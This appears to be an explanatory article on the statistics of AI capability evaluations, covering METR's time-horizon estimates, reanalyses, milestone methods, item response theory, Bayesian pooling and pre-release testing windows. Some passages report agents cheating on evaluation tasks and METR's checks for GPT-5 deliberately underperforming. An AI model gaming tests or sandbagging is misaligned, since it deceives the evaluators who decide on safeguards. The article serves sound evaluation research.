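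p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 2/3, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^1.5, or 1.5 hours. These values are close to METR's March 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The example curve predicts 99% success on one-minute tasks, 35% on 30-hour tasks and 20% on 96-hour tasks. METR's longest task is 30 hours, so it has no data for the part of the curve below 35%.

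The curve has only two adjustable values, so results at one end affect its fit at the other. If an agent gets better at the hardest tasks, the curve can become shallower, which can lower the agent's 80% horizon.

An agent that passes one task in a family will probably pass similar ones, so large families would have too much influence if every task counted equally. METR gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then has four times the weight of a family with one task, instead of 16 times.

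The 95% interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, and fits a new curve each time. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Reproducing all the published results takes roughly 300,000 fits, according to METR's Thomas Kwa. Because the bootstrap resamples tasks as well as runs, the interval accounts for how the horizon might differ on other tasks of the same kind, which makes it wider than one based on resampling runs alone.

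### Error bars near the end of the suite

Many of the 228 tasks, including the 82 that take a person less than four minutes, do not help measure a strong model. Short tasks let METR place old models such as GPT-2 on the chart, but a model that passes nearly all of them could have a horizon of two hours or 20 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less.

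Kwa wrote in January 2026 that METR's intervals had historically run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate is 2.7 times the lower limit, and the upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate. Kwa could not tell whether the true value was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

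The upper limit moved further because the data include no tasks longer than 30 hours. In some of the bootstrap's random draws, most of the long tasks are ones the model can do. The fitted curve then stays high through the longest tasks, so its 50% point lies beyond the data and depends on the formula used to extend the curve. The lower limit moved less because there are enough shorter tasks to rule out a horizon of a few minutes.

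Opus 4.6 followed in February, with a horizon two and a half times as long on a suite with the same 30-hour limit. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart on 8 May 2026, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. It added no more models to the chart over the summer, although newer ones such as GPT-5.5 were available.

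Comparisons between two models are a little more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because both models attempt the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, both horizons will be too high. Even so, Kwa advises against drawing conclusions from a 10% or 20% lead over the previous best model.

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than METR has in total. Fewer than 1% of those tasks would have to be broken or unfair, because otherwise even a perfect agent might never reach 99%.

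### More runs or more long tasks

METR reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These proportions are enough to estimate what extra runs would add.

Suppose there are 14 such tasks, and the agent has a 50% chance on each of the mixed ones. The average success rate is 50%, the between-task variance is 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.167, and the within-task variance is 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.083. The table uses the formula from the first section. Its last column converts the standard error into the factor by which the horizon would be off, assuming the slope is known to be 2/3 and only these tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%.

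| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error | Equivalent factor in the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 13.4 points | 2.3 |
| 14 | 6 | 11.4 points | 2.0 |
| 14 | Unlimited | 10.9 points | 1.9 |
| 28 | 1 | 9.4 points | 1.8 |
| 28 | 6 | 8.0 points | 1.6 |

Going from six runs per task to an unlimited number would reduce the standard error by only half a point, to 10.9 points. Adding seven tasks, for a total of 21, would give the same standard error with just one run per task. The curve is so shallow that a change of one standard error in the success rate can double or halve the horizon, as the last column shows.

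Nguyen and Fithian also found that when a model attempted a task several times in METR's data, all its runs had the same result in 83% of cases. If a run's chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length in human time, as METR's curve assumes, the figure would be about 60%. Tasks of equal length therefore differ a lot in difficulty, and a sixth or seventh run usually repeats the earlier result.

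METR's six to eight runs per task are still sensible, because a run costs much less than a new task. If four people attempt each new task, and an agent's run costs about 3% as much as one person's work, the human attempts alone cost about 133 times as much as a run. With this cost ratio and the variances above, Zhou and colleagues' rule for the best number of runs per task, √(cW/B), gives about eight. At $120 an hour, timing four people on a 16-hour task costs $7,680, excluding task design and failed attempts.

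Long tasks are expensive to make, and they are also hard to fit into METR's format. METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions at the start and a score at the end, but most work that takes a person months involves other people. Kwa points out that the suite has no tasks in which the agent exchanges messages with a human. It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that an agent matches a person who works alone for three years or one who gets regular feedback from a manager.

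### METR's audit of its own analysis

The bootstrap accounts for chance in which tasks and runs are in the data, but it takes the human times and the shape of the curve as given. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry tested how much these assumptions affect the estimates. Much of the note concerns Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, so its estimate depended most on them.

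METR had just corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalized large values of β. Such penalties, called regularization, are meant to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but this one made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, which passes most tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

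The table gives the audit's main results. Every row below the first starts from the corrected estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 11 minutes) |
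| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Adjusting for errors in human times | 36% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 38 minutes) |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors in human times | 55% lower for Opus 4.6 (5 hours 20 minutes) |

The choice of curve matters because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, while real agents occasionally fail them. In the fitting method, a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts ten times as much as a failure on one with a predicted rate of 50%. These unexpected failures therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

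Barry demonstrated the problem by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The audit tried eleven alternatives and checked how well each predicted a model's results on families left out of the fit. The best predictor was a version of METR's curve with the same slope for every model. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below the official figure.

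Developers might also have trained a model on public tasks, even by accident. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts a 12-hour horizon by almost five hours, and almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench. On four of the RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the high scores were probably genuine. If so, the drop shows how much a horizon estimate can depend on a handful of tasks, and removing them doesn't correct an error.

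The human times are also very uncertain. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks are listed among the longest because the people who tried them were unusually slow, so the longest listed times tend to be too long.

To estimate the effect, Barry added artificial errors to the human times, measured how much the horizon changed and extended the trend back to zero error. This gave the 36% reduction, though Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and about 60%.

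The adjustments overlap, so readers can't add the percentages. The curve with a shared slope already gives a lower horizon, and correcting for errors in human times reduces that horizon by only another 6%. After that correction, the four curves that gave usable results put Opus 4.6's horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

Barry concluded that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates inside METR's intervals, and that task selection is a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Both points are fair, but intervals this wide would contain almost any plausible answer. Nearly all the changes also lower recent 50% horizons, so the audit gives good reason to put a single best guess for Opus 4.6 nearer eight hours than 12.

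### What outside reanalyses changed

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with METR's results for 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which models passed it, then compared these estimates with the human times.

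Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this, their methods predicted results on unseen task families better than a version of METR's curve did, on all 12 of their measures.

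The correction mainly affects models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. Some of their new estimates fall outside METR's published 95% intervals, which shows that an interval can be wrong when the curve used to calculate it has the wrong shape. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis gives little reason to revise the horizons of the models that were newest at the time.

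Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks that take humans more than 30 hours. If it levels off again, a small improvement in a model would produce a large jump in its horizon, and if it rises steeply, a large improvement would barely change the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside any new horizons, because checks that assume a straight line would not detect a change in slope.

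They also scored each model's ability without converting task difficulty into human time. Once rescaled, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of which models are more capable, and by how much, even where their meaning in hours is doubtful.

The second reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's (2026) LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treated each human time as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons. This made the horizons' intervals 14% wider. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

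METR ignores failed human attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer. Counting this evidence raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would offset much of the reduction that Barry found from errors in human times and so weakens the case for lowering METR's estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

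### Why the growth rate is firmer than any single horizon

A doubling time depends on the ratios between horizons, so it does not change if all the human times are wrong by the same factor. Suppose one model has a horizon of 15 minutes and another, released two years later, has a horizon of four hours. That is a 16-fold increase, or four doublings, so the doubling time is six months. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, the true horizons are 7.5 minutes and two hours, which is still a 16-fold increase and a doubling time of six months.

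Errors that affect each model separately don't cancel in this way, but they average out over many models and have less effect on the estimated growth rate over a long period. For example, suppose 12 models are released at even intervals over four years, with a true doubling time of six months. If each horizon estimate has a 95% interval of a factor of two either way and the errors are independent, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the estimates gives a doubling time with a 95% interval of about 5.4 to 6.8 months, which is within about 13% of the true value.

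METR's original paper measured a doubling in time horizon every six to seven months. Kwa defends METR's work by arguing that this rate matters more than any model's exact horizon. For example, it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because later models' horizons are thousands of times longer.

Errors that grow with task length are more harmful. Over four years with a six-month doubling time, horizons double eight times. If METR overstates the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two and gets the shortest ones right, horizons really doubled seven times, and the true doubling time is 6.9 months, which is only modestly longer. But if the overstatement developed entirely within the last year, horizons doubled once that year instead of twice, and the true doubling time for that year was 12 months. A claim that growth has recently sped up is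 therefore much weaker than a claim about the long-run trend.

This kind of error is some cause for concern because most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, not measured ones. Kwa reports that Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, warned that systematic errors in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short compared with the rest. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the measured one. The public data can't be used to check whether this happened.

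### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models also match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on most of its coding and optimization tasks, and they are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

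A doubling time of 3.6 months is much shorter than the original six to seven months. Two of METR's figures allow a rough check. The best horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November, 20 months later, which is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. If the true horizon in November was half as long (13.5 hours), the doubling time would be 5.3 months, and if it was twice as long (54 hours), 3.5 months.

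If the horizon had kept doubling every 6.5 months, the November horizon would be only about 8.4 hours. METR's November figure would then be too high by a factor of 3.2 relative to its March 2025 figure. The harshest combination in the table above reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of only 2.2, so the acceleration is probably real, although its exact rate is less certain.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the change of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the earlier suite in January, it acknowledged that updating the pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria slightly changes what it estimates. A trend across the old and new tasks could therefore reflect some of this change as well as improvement in the models. Testing several older models on the new tasks would help separate the two, because any consistent shift in their horizons would have to come from the tasks.

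*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that METR's time horizons and their growth both mislead about real work. One extrapolation, which converts scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results into METR-style horizons, gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate on 1 September. Naam compares this with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated horizon was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

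Much of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's November figure of 27 hours was for 50% success. With a slope of 2/3, as in the example at the start of this section, the 80% horizon would be one-eighth as long, or about 3.4 hours. That is 17 times OpenAI's figure and 22 times Google's.

The remaining gap is large but compatible with METR's results. METR uses self-contained tasks with automatic scoring, and compares agents with people who have little background knowledge of a project, such as new hires. Company staff know their own code and do that work much faster, so the same job counts as a shorter task. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It also found that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

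Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is a more serious challenge, because a constant gap between test tasks and real work would not change the growth rate. But four months is barely more than one doubling time at METR's latest rate, and a twofold error in either month's estimate could hide a doubling or create a false one.

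## Google DeepMind's milestone method and other ways to learn more from few runs

An agent that succeeds 6% of the time has a 54% chance of failing ten runs in a row, and only a 12% chance of succeeding more than once in those ten. After ten failures, a tester can't tell this agent from one that will never succeed, or from one that succeeds 20% of the time and was unlucky. Hundreds of runs would distinguish them, but few testers can do that many when each run takes hours. Testers can instead combine a few runs with an assumption, for example that the task divides neatly into stages or that a new model resembles earlier ones. This greatly reduces the noise if the assumption is good but biases the result if it is wrong, and assumptions based on older models are most likely to be wrong for a new one.

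### The milestone method

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two methods of this kind to test for dangerous capabilities, such as an agent's ability to acquire resources by itself. Their milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent has to pass in a fixed order. Testers start the agent several times at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and then multiply the pass rates:

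P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a task has four stages and the agent has a 50% chance of passing each. Its true success rate is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Ten full runs have a 52% chance of producing no successes, and one success gives an estimate of 10%, so the direct estimate can't be very close to the true rate. With n runs and a true rate of p, the standard error as a share of p is √((1 − p)/(np)), which is 122% for ten runs.

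For the same cost, the tester could make ten attempts at each of the four stages, a total of 40 runs that are each a quarter of the full length. The estimated pass rate for each stage has a relative variance of 0.5/(10 × 0.5) = 0.1, and the product of the four pass rates has a relative standard error of √(1.1⁴ − 1), or 68%. It would take about 32 full runs to get the same relative standard error. The chance that the estimate is zero also falls from 52% to 0.4%.

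This comparison assumes that failed runs cost as much as successful ones. If a full run ends at the stage where it fails, it covers 1.9 stages on average, and the same budget pays for about 21 full runs, which give an estimate with a relative standard error of 84%. The milestone method is still better, but by less. Its advantage grows as success becomes rarer. For a task with two stages, each with a 5% success rate, 100 attempts per stage give an estimate with about a tenth of the variance of 100 full runs.

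The improvement comes from starting runs at the later stages, so testers can't get it by recording how far full runs went. If five of ten full runs pass the first stage, three of those pass the second, one passes the third and none finishes, the product of the pass rates is 5/10 × 3/5 × 1/3 × 0/1 = 0, the same as the direct estimate.

### Expert best-of-N

Phuong and colleagues' second method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks with stages that the agent never passes. At every step the model writes N possible continuations, which testers sort by the probability the model assigns to them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks the continuation in place i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

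1 / (i(i + 1))

The factor is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an endless list of continuations the factors add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities that the agent would have made each choice without help. If the expert picks the first, first and third continuations in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%.

### Both methods against 100 full runs

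In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked both methods on ten tasks easy enough to measure directly. The tasks had between two and eight stages and involved running code and solving logic and maths problems. For each task, the team made 100 full runs with GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5, 100 attempts at each stage, and three runs in which an expert chose from 16 continuations at each step. They graded the full runs once by the final answer alone and once by whether the agent also submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The table shows five of the tasks and the average of all ten.

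| Task | Full runs: right final answer | Full runs: every stage right, in order | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a program twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculating freon volumes | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
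| Average of all ten tasks | 58% | 46% | 44% | 3% |

Both methods reduced the variance but gave estimates that were too low. The milestone estimate was below the rate of correct final answers on all ten tasks. On seven tasks, that rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval, although on two of the seven it was outside by less than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 full runs.

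The milestone method estimates the chance of success by one route, but agents often find others. In 33 of the 100 scavenger hunts, the agent gave the right final answer without completing every stage as planned. When Højmark and colleagues counted only runs that followed the planned route, the estimates were accurate on nine of the ten tasks. They had chosen tasks whose stages have a natural order, so the bias from ignoring other routes is likely to be larger on open-ended work such as debugging a large program, where an agent can fix the errors in many orders.

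The exception was the task of editing a program twice, which shows another weakness of the method. The team normally started each stage from the agent's own successful attempts at the previous one. Only seven attempts passed this task's first stage, and their poor work made the second stage harder. When the team started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, above the true rate.

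Expert best-of-N did far worse, because the factor for a step can never exceed one half, even when almost any continuation would make progress and the correct factor is close to 1. On the doubling task, the agent only has to submit 1, then 2, then 4 and so on. The method's estimate was 0.4%, or (1/2)⁸, because the expert accepted the first continuation at each of eight trivial steps. Rescaling the estimates can't fix this, because adding enough trivial steps to an easy task gives it the same estimate as a hard one while barely changing the agent's real chance of success. Højmark and colleagues also left failed expert runs out of the average, which raised the estimates.

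When a test measures a harmful capability, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to conclude that a model doesn't need safeguards. For the program-editing task, the milestone estimate of the success rate was 0.1% and the measured rate was 3%. If an attacker can make 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 5% at the estimated rate and 78% at the measured rate. A high milestone estimate is still good evidence that an agent is capable, provided that the prepared starting points are no better than what the agent would have produced itself, but a low estimate is much weaker evidence that the agent is not capable.

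### Ten failures at every stage

Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra models failed all ten attempts at every stage of "Implement paper", one of Phuong and colleagues' four-stage tasks. The paper reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one try. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give a 97.5% upper limit of about 9%, more than 200 times as high. Most of that difference comes from assuming that the agent has to get past four separate obstacles.

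The bound also applies only to a single try. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the same record to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, counting each attempt at a stage separately. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps each stage it has passed.

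When success is rare, an agent with a chance p of passing each of k stages has a probability of roughly Bp^k of finishing within B attempts if it has to start again after each failure, and roughly (Bp)^k/k! if it keeps its progress. With four stages, doubling the number of attempts doubles the probability of finishing in the first case but multiplies it by 16 in the second. Many real tasks are closer to the second case because, for example, software that an agent has installed stays installed.

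Both figures rely on two further conditions that the test doesn't check. The agent must have no other route to the goal, and its chance of passing a stage must never be higher than the chance measured from the prepared starting point. The second condition fails when success at different stages has a hidden common cause. Suppose an agent passes each of two stages 10% of the time when tested from a fresh start, but both successes depend on the same lucky choice of plan. Multiplying the rates gives 1%, but the true chance of passing both is 10%.

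### Fewer tasks, chosen by difficulty

Testers can also save money by running only the most informative tasks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses past results to estimate an ability θ for each agent and a difficulty b for each task. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the agent passes with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

If the tasks' difficulties are already known, a few tasks are enough to estimate a new agent's ability. The standard error of θ is about 1/√Σp(1 − p), summed over the tasks attempted. Tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of passing therefore provide the most information, and 20 of them provide as much as about 56 tasks that it passes 90% of the time. The model then predicts results on tasks the agent has never tried. An agent that passes 12 of 20 tasks of difficulty 0 has an estimated ability of 0.41, which implies a 17% chance of passing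 a task of difficulty 2 and a 3% chance at difficulty 4.

The savings can be large for tests made of short questions. Hugging Face cites tinyBenchmarks, a method that used item response theory to replace 14,000 questions with 100, with an error of about 2%. On HELM, a large collection of language model tests, researchers cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking.

Agent tests start with far fewer tasks, so there is less to cut. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. GAIA shrank from 165 tasks to 82, saving about $70 for a typical agent.

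The reduced suites ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means an identical order). Choosing the same number of tasks at random often worked almost as well. On Terminal-Bench, both approaches averaged 0.98. The filter helped more on CORE-Bench, where it averaged 0.90 and random choice averaged 0.78, with a worst case of 0.59. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the reduced and full scores come from the same runs, so a lucky run raises both. A fresh run of the reduced suite would agree less well with the old full score.

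Predicted scores were much less reliable than predicted rankings. With the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when the test agents resembled earlier ones, but only 65% when they used an unfamiliar scaffold. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the filter for claims about absolute capability.

The filter relies on tasks of middling difficulty for earlier agents also being informative for the new one. A much stronger model may pass nearly all of them, and the tester will have left out the tasks that would show its limits. This is a serious flaw in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a new ability may first appear on tasks that every earlier model failed. Ndzomga recommends a full run after any large jump in capability. The filter also needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and it didn't work on SciCode,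 where only four of 65 tasks were in the middle range.

Item response theory makes the stronger assumption that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. A new model can violate this assumption by mastering one kind of task, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did with the RE-Bench tasks in METR's suite. The model's ability score would then be too low for that kind of task and too high for the rest.

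*Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies the theory to coding agents and simplifies it further by treating an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the model and one for the scaffold. A tester can then predict the ability of a new pairing from earlier results with its model and its scaffold, and adjust the prediction by running a few well-chosen tasks. The simplification fails on Online Mind2Web, where switching from the SeeAct scaffold to Browser-Use helped Claude Sonnet 4 but hurt GPT-5, so no single number per scaffold fits both models.

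*EarlyEval* (2026) keeps all the tasks but stops each run early and predicts the outcome from the completed part. The predictions are likely to underrate a new model that recovers from early mistakes more often than the models used to train the predictor.

### Borrowing information from other tasks

When an agent has only a few runs on each task, its results on similar tasks can help to fill the gap. Hierarchical Bayesian models do this by treating the success rates on different tasks as draws from a common distribution, which the model estimates from all the data together. In a simple version, an agent with s successes in n runs of one task gets the estimate

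(s + α) / (n + α + β)

Here α/(α + β) is the average success rate across the tasks, and α + β is how many runs this shared information is worth. Suppose the average is 30% and the agent fails all five runs of one task. If the shared information is worth ten runs, the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. If it is worth one run, because success rates vary widely between tasks, the estimate is 0.3/6, or 5%. In either case, running the task more times reduces the influence of the other tasks.

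In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe free software from the UK AI Security Institute for such models. They designed it partly for tests with fewer than 20 results, which they expect to become more common because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. One of their examples uses results from four AI models on GAIA, with about ten runs per task. On most tasks, the agents either passed every time or failed every time. A standard binomial model fits such data badly because it gives similar tasks the same success rate. A beta-binomial model fits better because it gives each task its own rate.

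In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek similarly added a beta-binomial component to the Rasch model. On a mathematics competition and a test of tool use, this hardly changed agents' rankings, but it showed that standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

According to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, HiBayES's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning on an agentic benchmark were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of results. This stability is useful for small tests, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because an estimate that relied entirely on prior assumptions would stay the same even if it were wrong.

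Pooling results across tasks or models makes up for missing data by assuming that they are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about another. This assumption can hide the very result a safety test is meant to detect. Suppose an agent averages 10% across other tasks, and the formula gives that average the same weight as 20 runs. If the agent then passes 5 of 10 runs on a new hacking task, its estimated success rate is (2 + 5)/(20 + 10), or 23%, instead of the observed 50%. That adjustment is sensible if the five successes were mostly luck, but misleading if the agent is unusually good at hacking. Testers can guard against this by reporting the raw result beside the adjusted one and checking how much the estimate changes under other plausible assumptions.

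One of the paper's rules for comparing models is also unreliable with small samples. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. By the Wilson method, 3 successes in 10 runs give an interval of 11% to 60%, and 30 in 100 give 22% to 40%. The rule would call these two models equivalent, but the first model's true success rate could be half or twice the second's, so the tester doesn't know whether they are equal.

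### Predicting many attempts from a few

A tester may want to know how often an agent would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts (its pass@1,000), but have money for only ten. The usual formula for pass@k needs at least k runs of each task, so the tester has to extrapolate. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) does this by fitting a beta distribution to the success rates of different tasks. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). It can describe tasks of similar difficulty or a mixture of very easy and very hard ones. The predicted pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over this distribution, where p is a task's success rate.

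Pass@k depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its average. With α = 1 and β = 9, the average success rate is 10% and pass@100 is 92%. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the average is still 10%, but pass@100 is only 41%, because many problems have success rates close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, for large k, the share of problems still unsolved shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). Ten times as many attempts would cut that share by 90% in the first case and by only 21% in the second.

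The results at large k therefore depend almost entirely on the hardest problems. Whether the agent solves a problem 25% or 75% of the time hardly matters, since it will almost certainly solve it within 100 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues give most of the extra attempts to the problems that look hardest. They checked their predictions against 10,000 attempts per problem, and the predictions were at least as good as those of earlier methods for every model, budget and value of k they tried. Most of this improvement may come from the better statistical fit. They had difficulty isolating the benefit of the extra attempts on their real data, although it was large in some simulations.

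The method makes up for the missing attempts by assuming that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, and that attempts at the same problem are independent and equally likely to succeed. The beta distribution can make an agent look too capable because it gives every problem some chance of success. The predicted pass@k therefore always approaches 100% as k grows, even if the agent lacks a skill that some of the tasks require. Ten failures aren't enough to distinguish a task with a 1% success rate from an impossible one, but in 1,000 attempts the agent would almost certainly solve the 1% task at least once.

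The second assumption can make an agent look less capable than it is, because it rules out learning from earlier attempts. An agent that keeps notes on its failures, or finds tools left by a previous run, may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first. The method also needs results from many problems to estimate the distribution, so ten failures on a single simulated network aren't enough for a reliable forecast of 1,000 attempts.

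## How much time evaluators get before a model is released

Statistical methods can reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs, but a test also takes calendar time. Outside evaluators testing a model before release have to finish within the testing window, the time between when the developer gives them access and the release date. More money can pay for more runs at once, but it does much less to speed up debugging or reading transcripts.

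### What has to fit in the window

According to METR's web page, staff begin a time horizon measurement by connecting the new model to their own software. If the model isn't public yet, they also have to set up access controls and debug any unfamiliar behaviour in the API, through which their software sends requests to the model. In the next step, elicitation, they try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. METR computes the result from a separate, larger test set to avoid tuning the scaffold to the tasks it scores.

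METR then launches six runs of each test task, about 1,000 in total. These should take about a day, but the software that runs the tasks breaks or the tasks need fixing, and METR has to restart some of the runs. Afterwards, language models and keyword searches flag possible cheating. Staff also look for cheating by hand and check whether the agent had enough tokens to finish. Several people then review the flagged runs and agree on any changes to the scores. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

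If the runs take one working day out of five to ten, they use 10% to 20% of the time. Doubling the number of runs might add a day, or no time at all if the developer's servers can handle twice as many requests. Reading the transcripts takes longer. At ten minutes per transcript, 1,000 transcripts would take one person 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. If reviewers read only the tenth that the automatic checks flag, the reading takes 17 hours, but reviewers will miss any problems the checks didn't flag.

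One to two weeks is probably close to the minimum time for an evaluation. METR's list of its evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes two Chinese models that it tested without the developer's involvement, and therefore without a release deadline. Its reports on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came out 48 and 44 days after the models were released. METR was also doing other work in those weeks, so the testing itself took less time.

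### Windows in 2025 and 2026

METR tested OpenAI's o3 over about three weeks before its release in April 2025. It used only simple scaffolds and expected more elicitation to raise the scores. METR's Lucas Sato says METR shared an interim report on GPT-5 with OpenAI on 1 August 2025. The final report came out six days later. OpenAI also let METR see the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says an AI review of that reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

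The table lists these two tests and METR's later ones for which it published a summary in 2026.

| Model and release | Time | Access | METR's caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | About 3 weeks | API | Simple scaffolds only |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Interim report 6 days before the final one | Model's reasoning, checklist answers | Method needs considerable work for stronger models |
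| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | No figure given | API, a little company information | 38 tasks, no upper limit found, more time needed |
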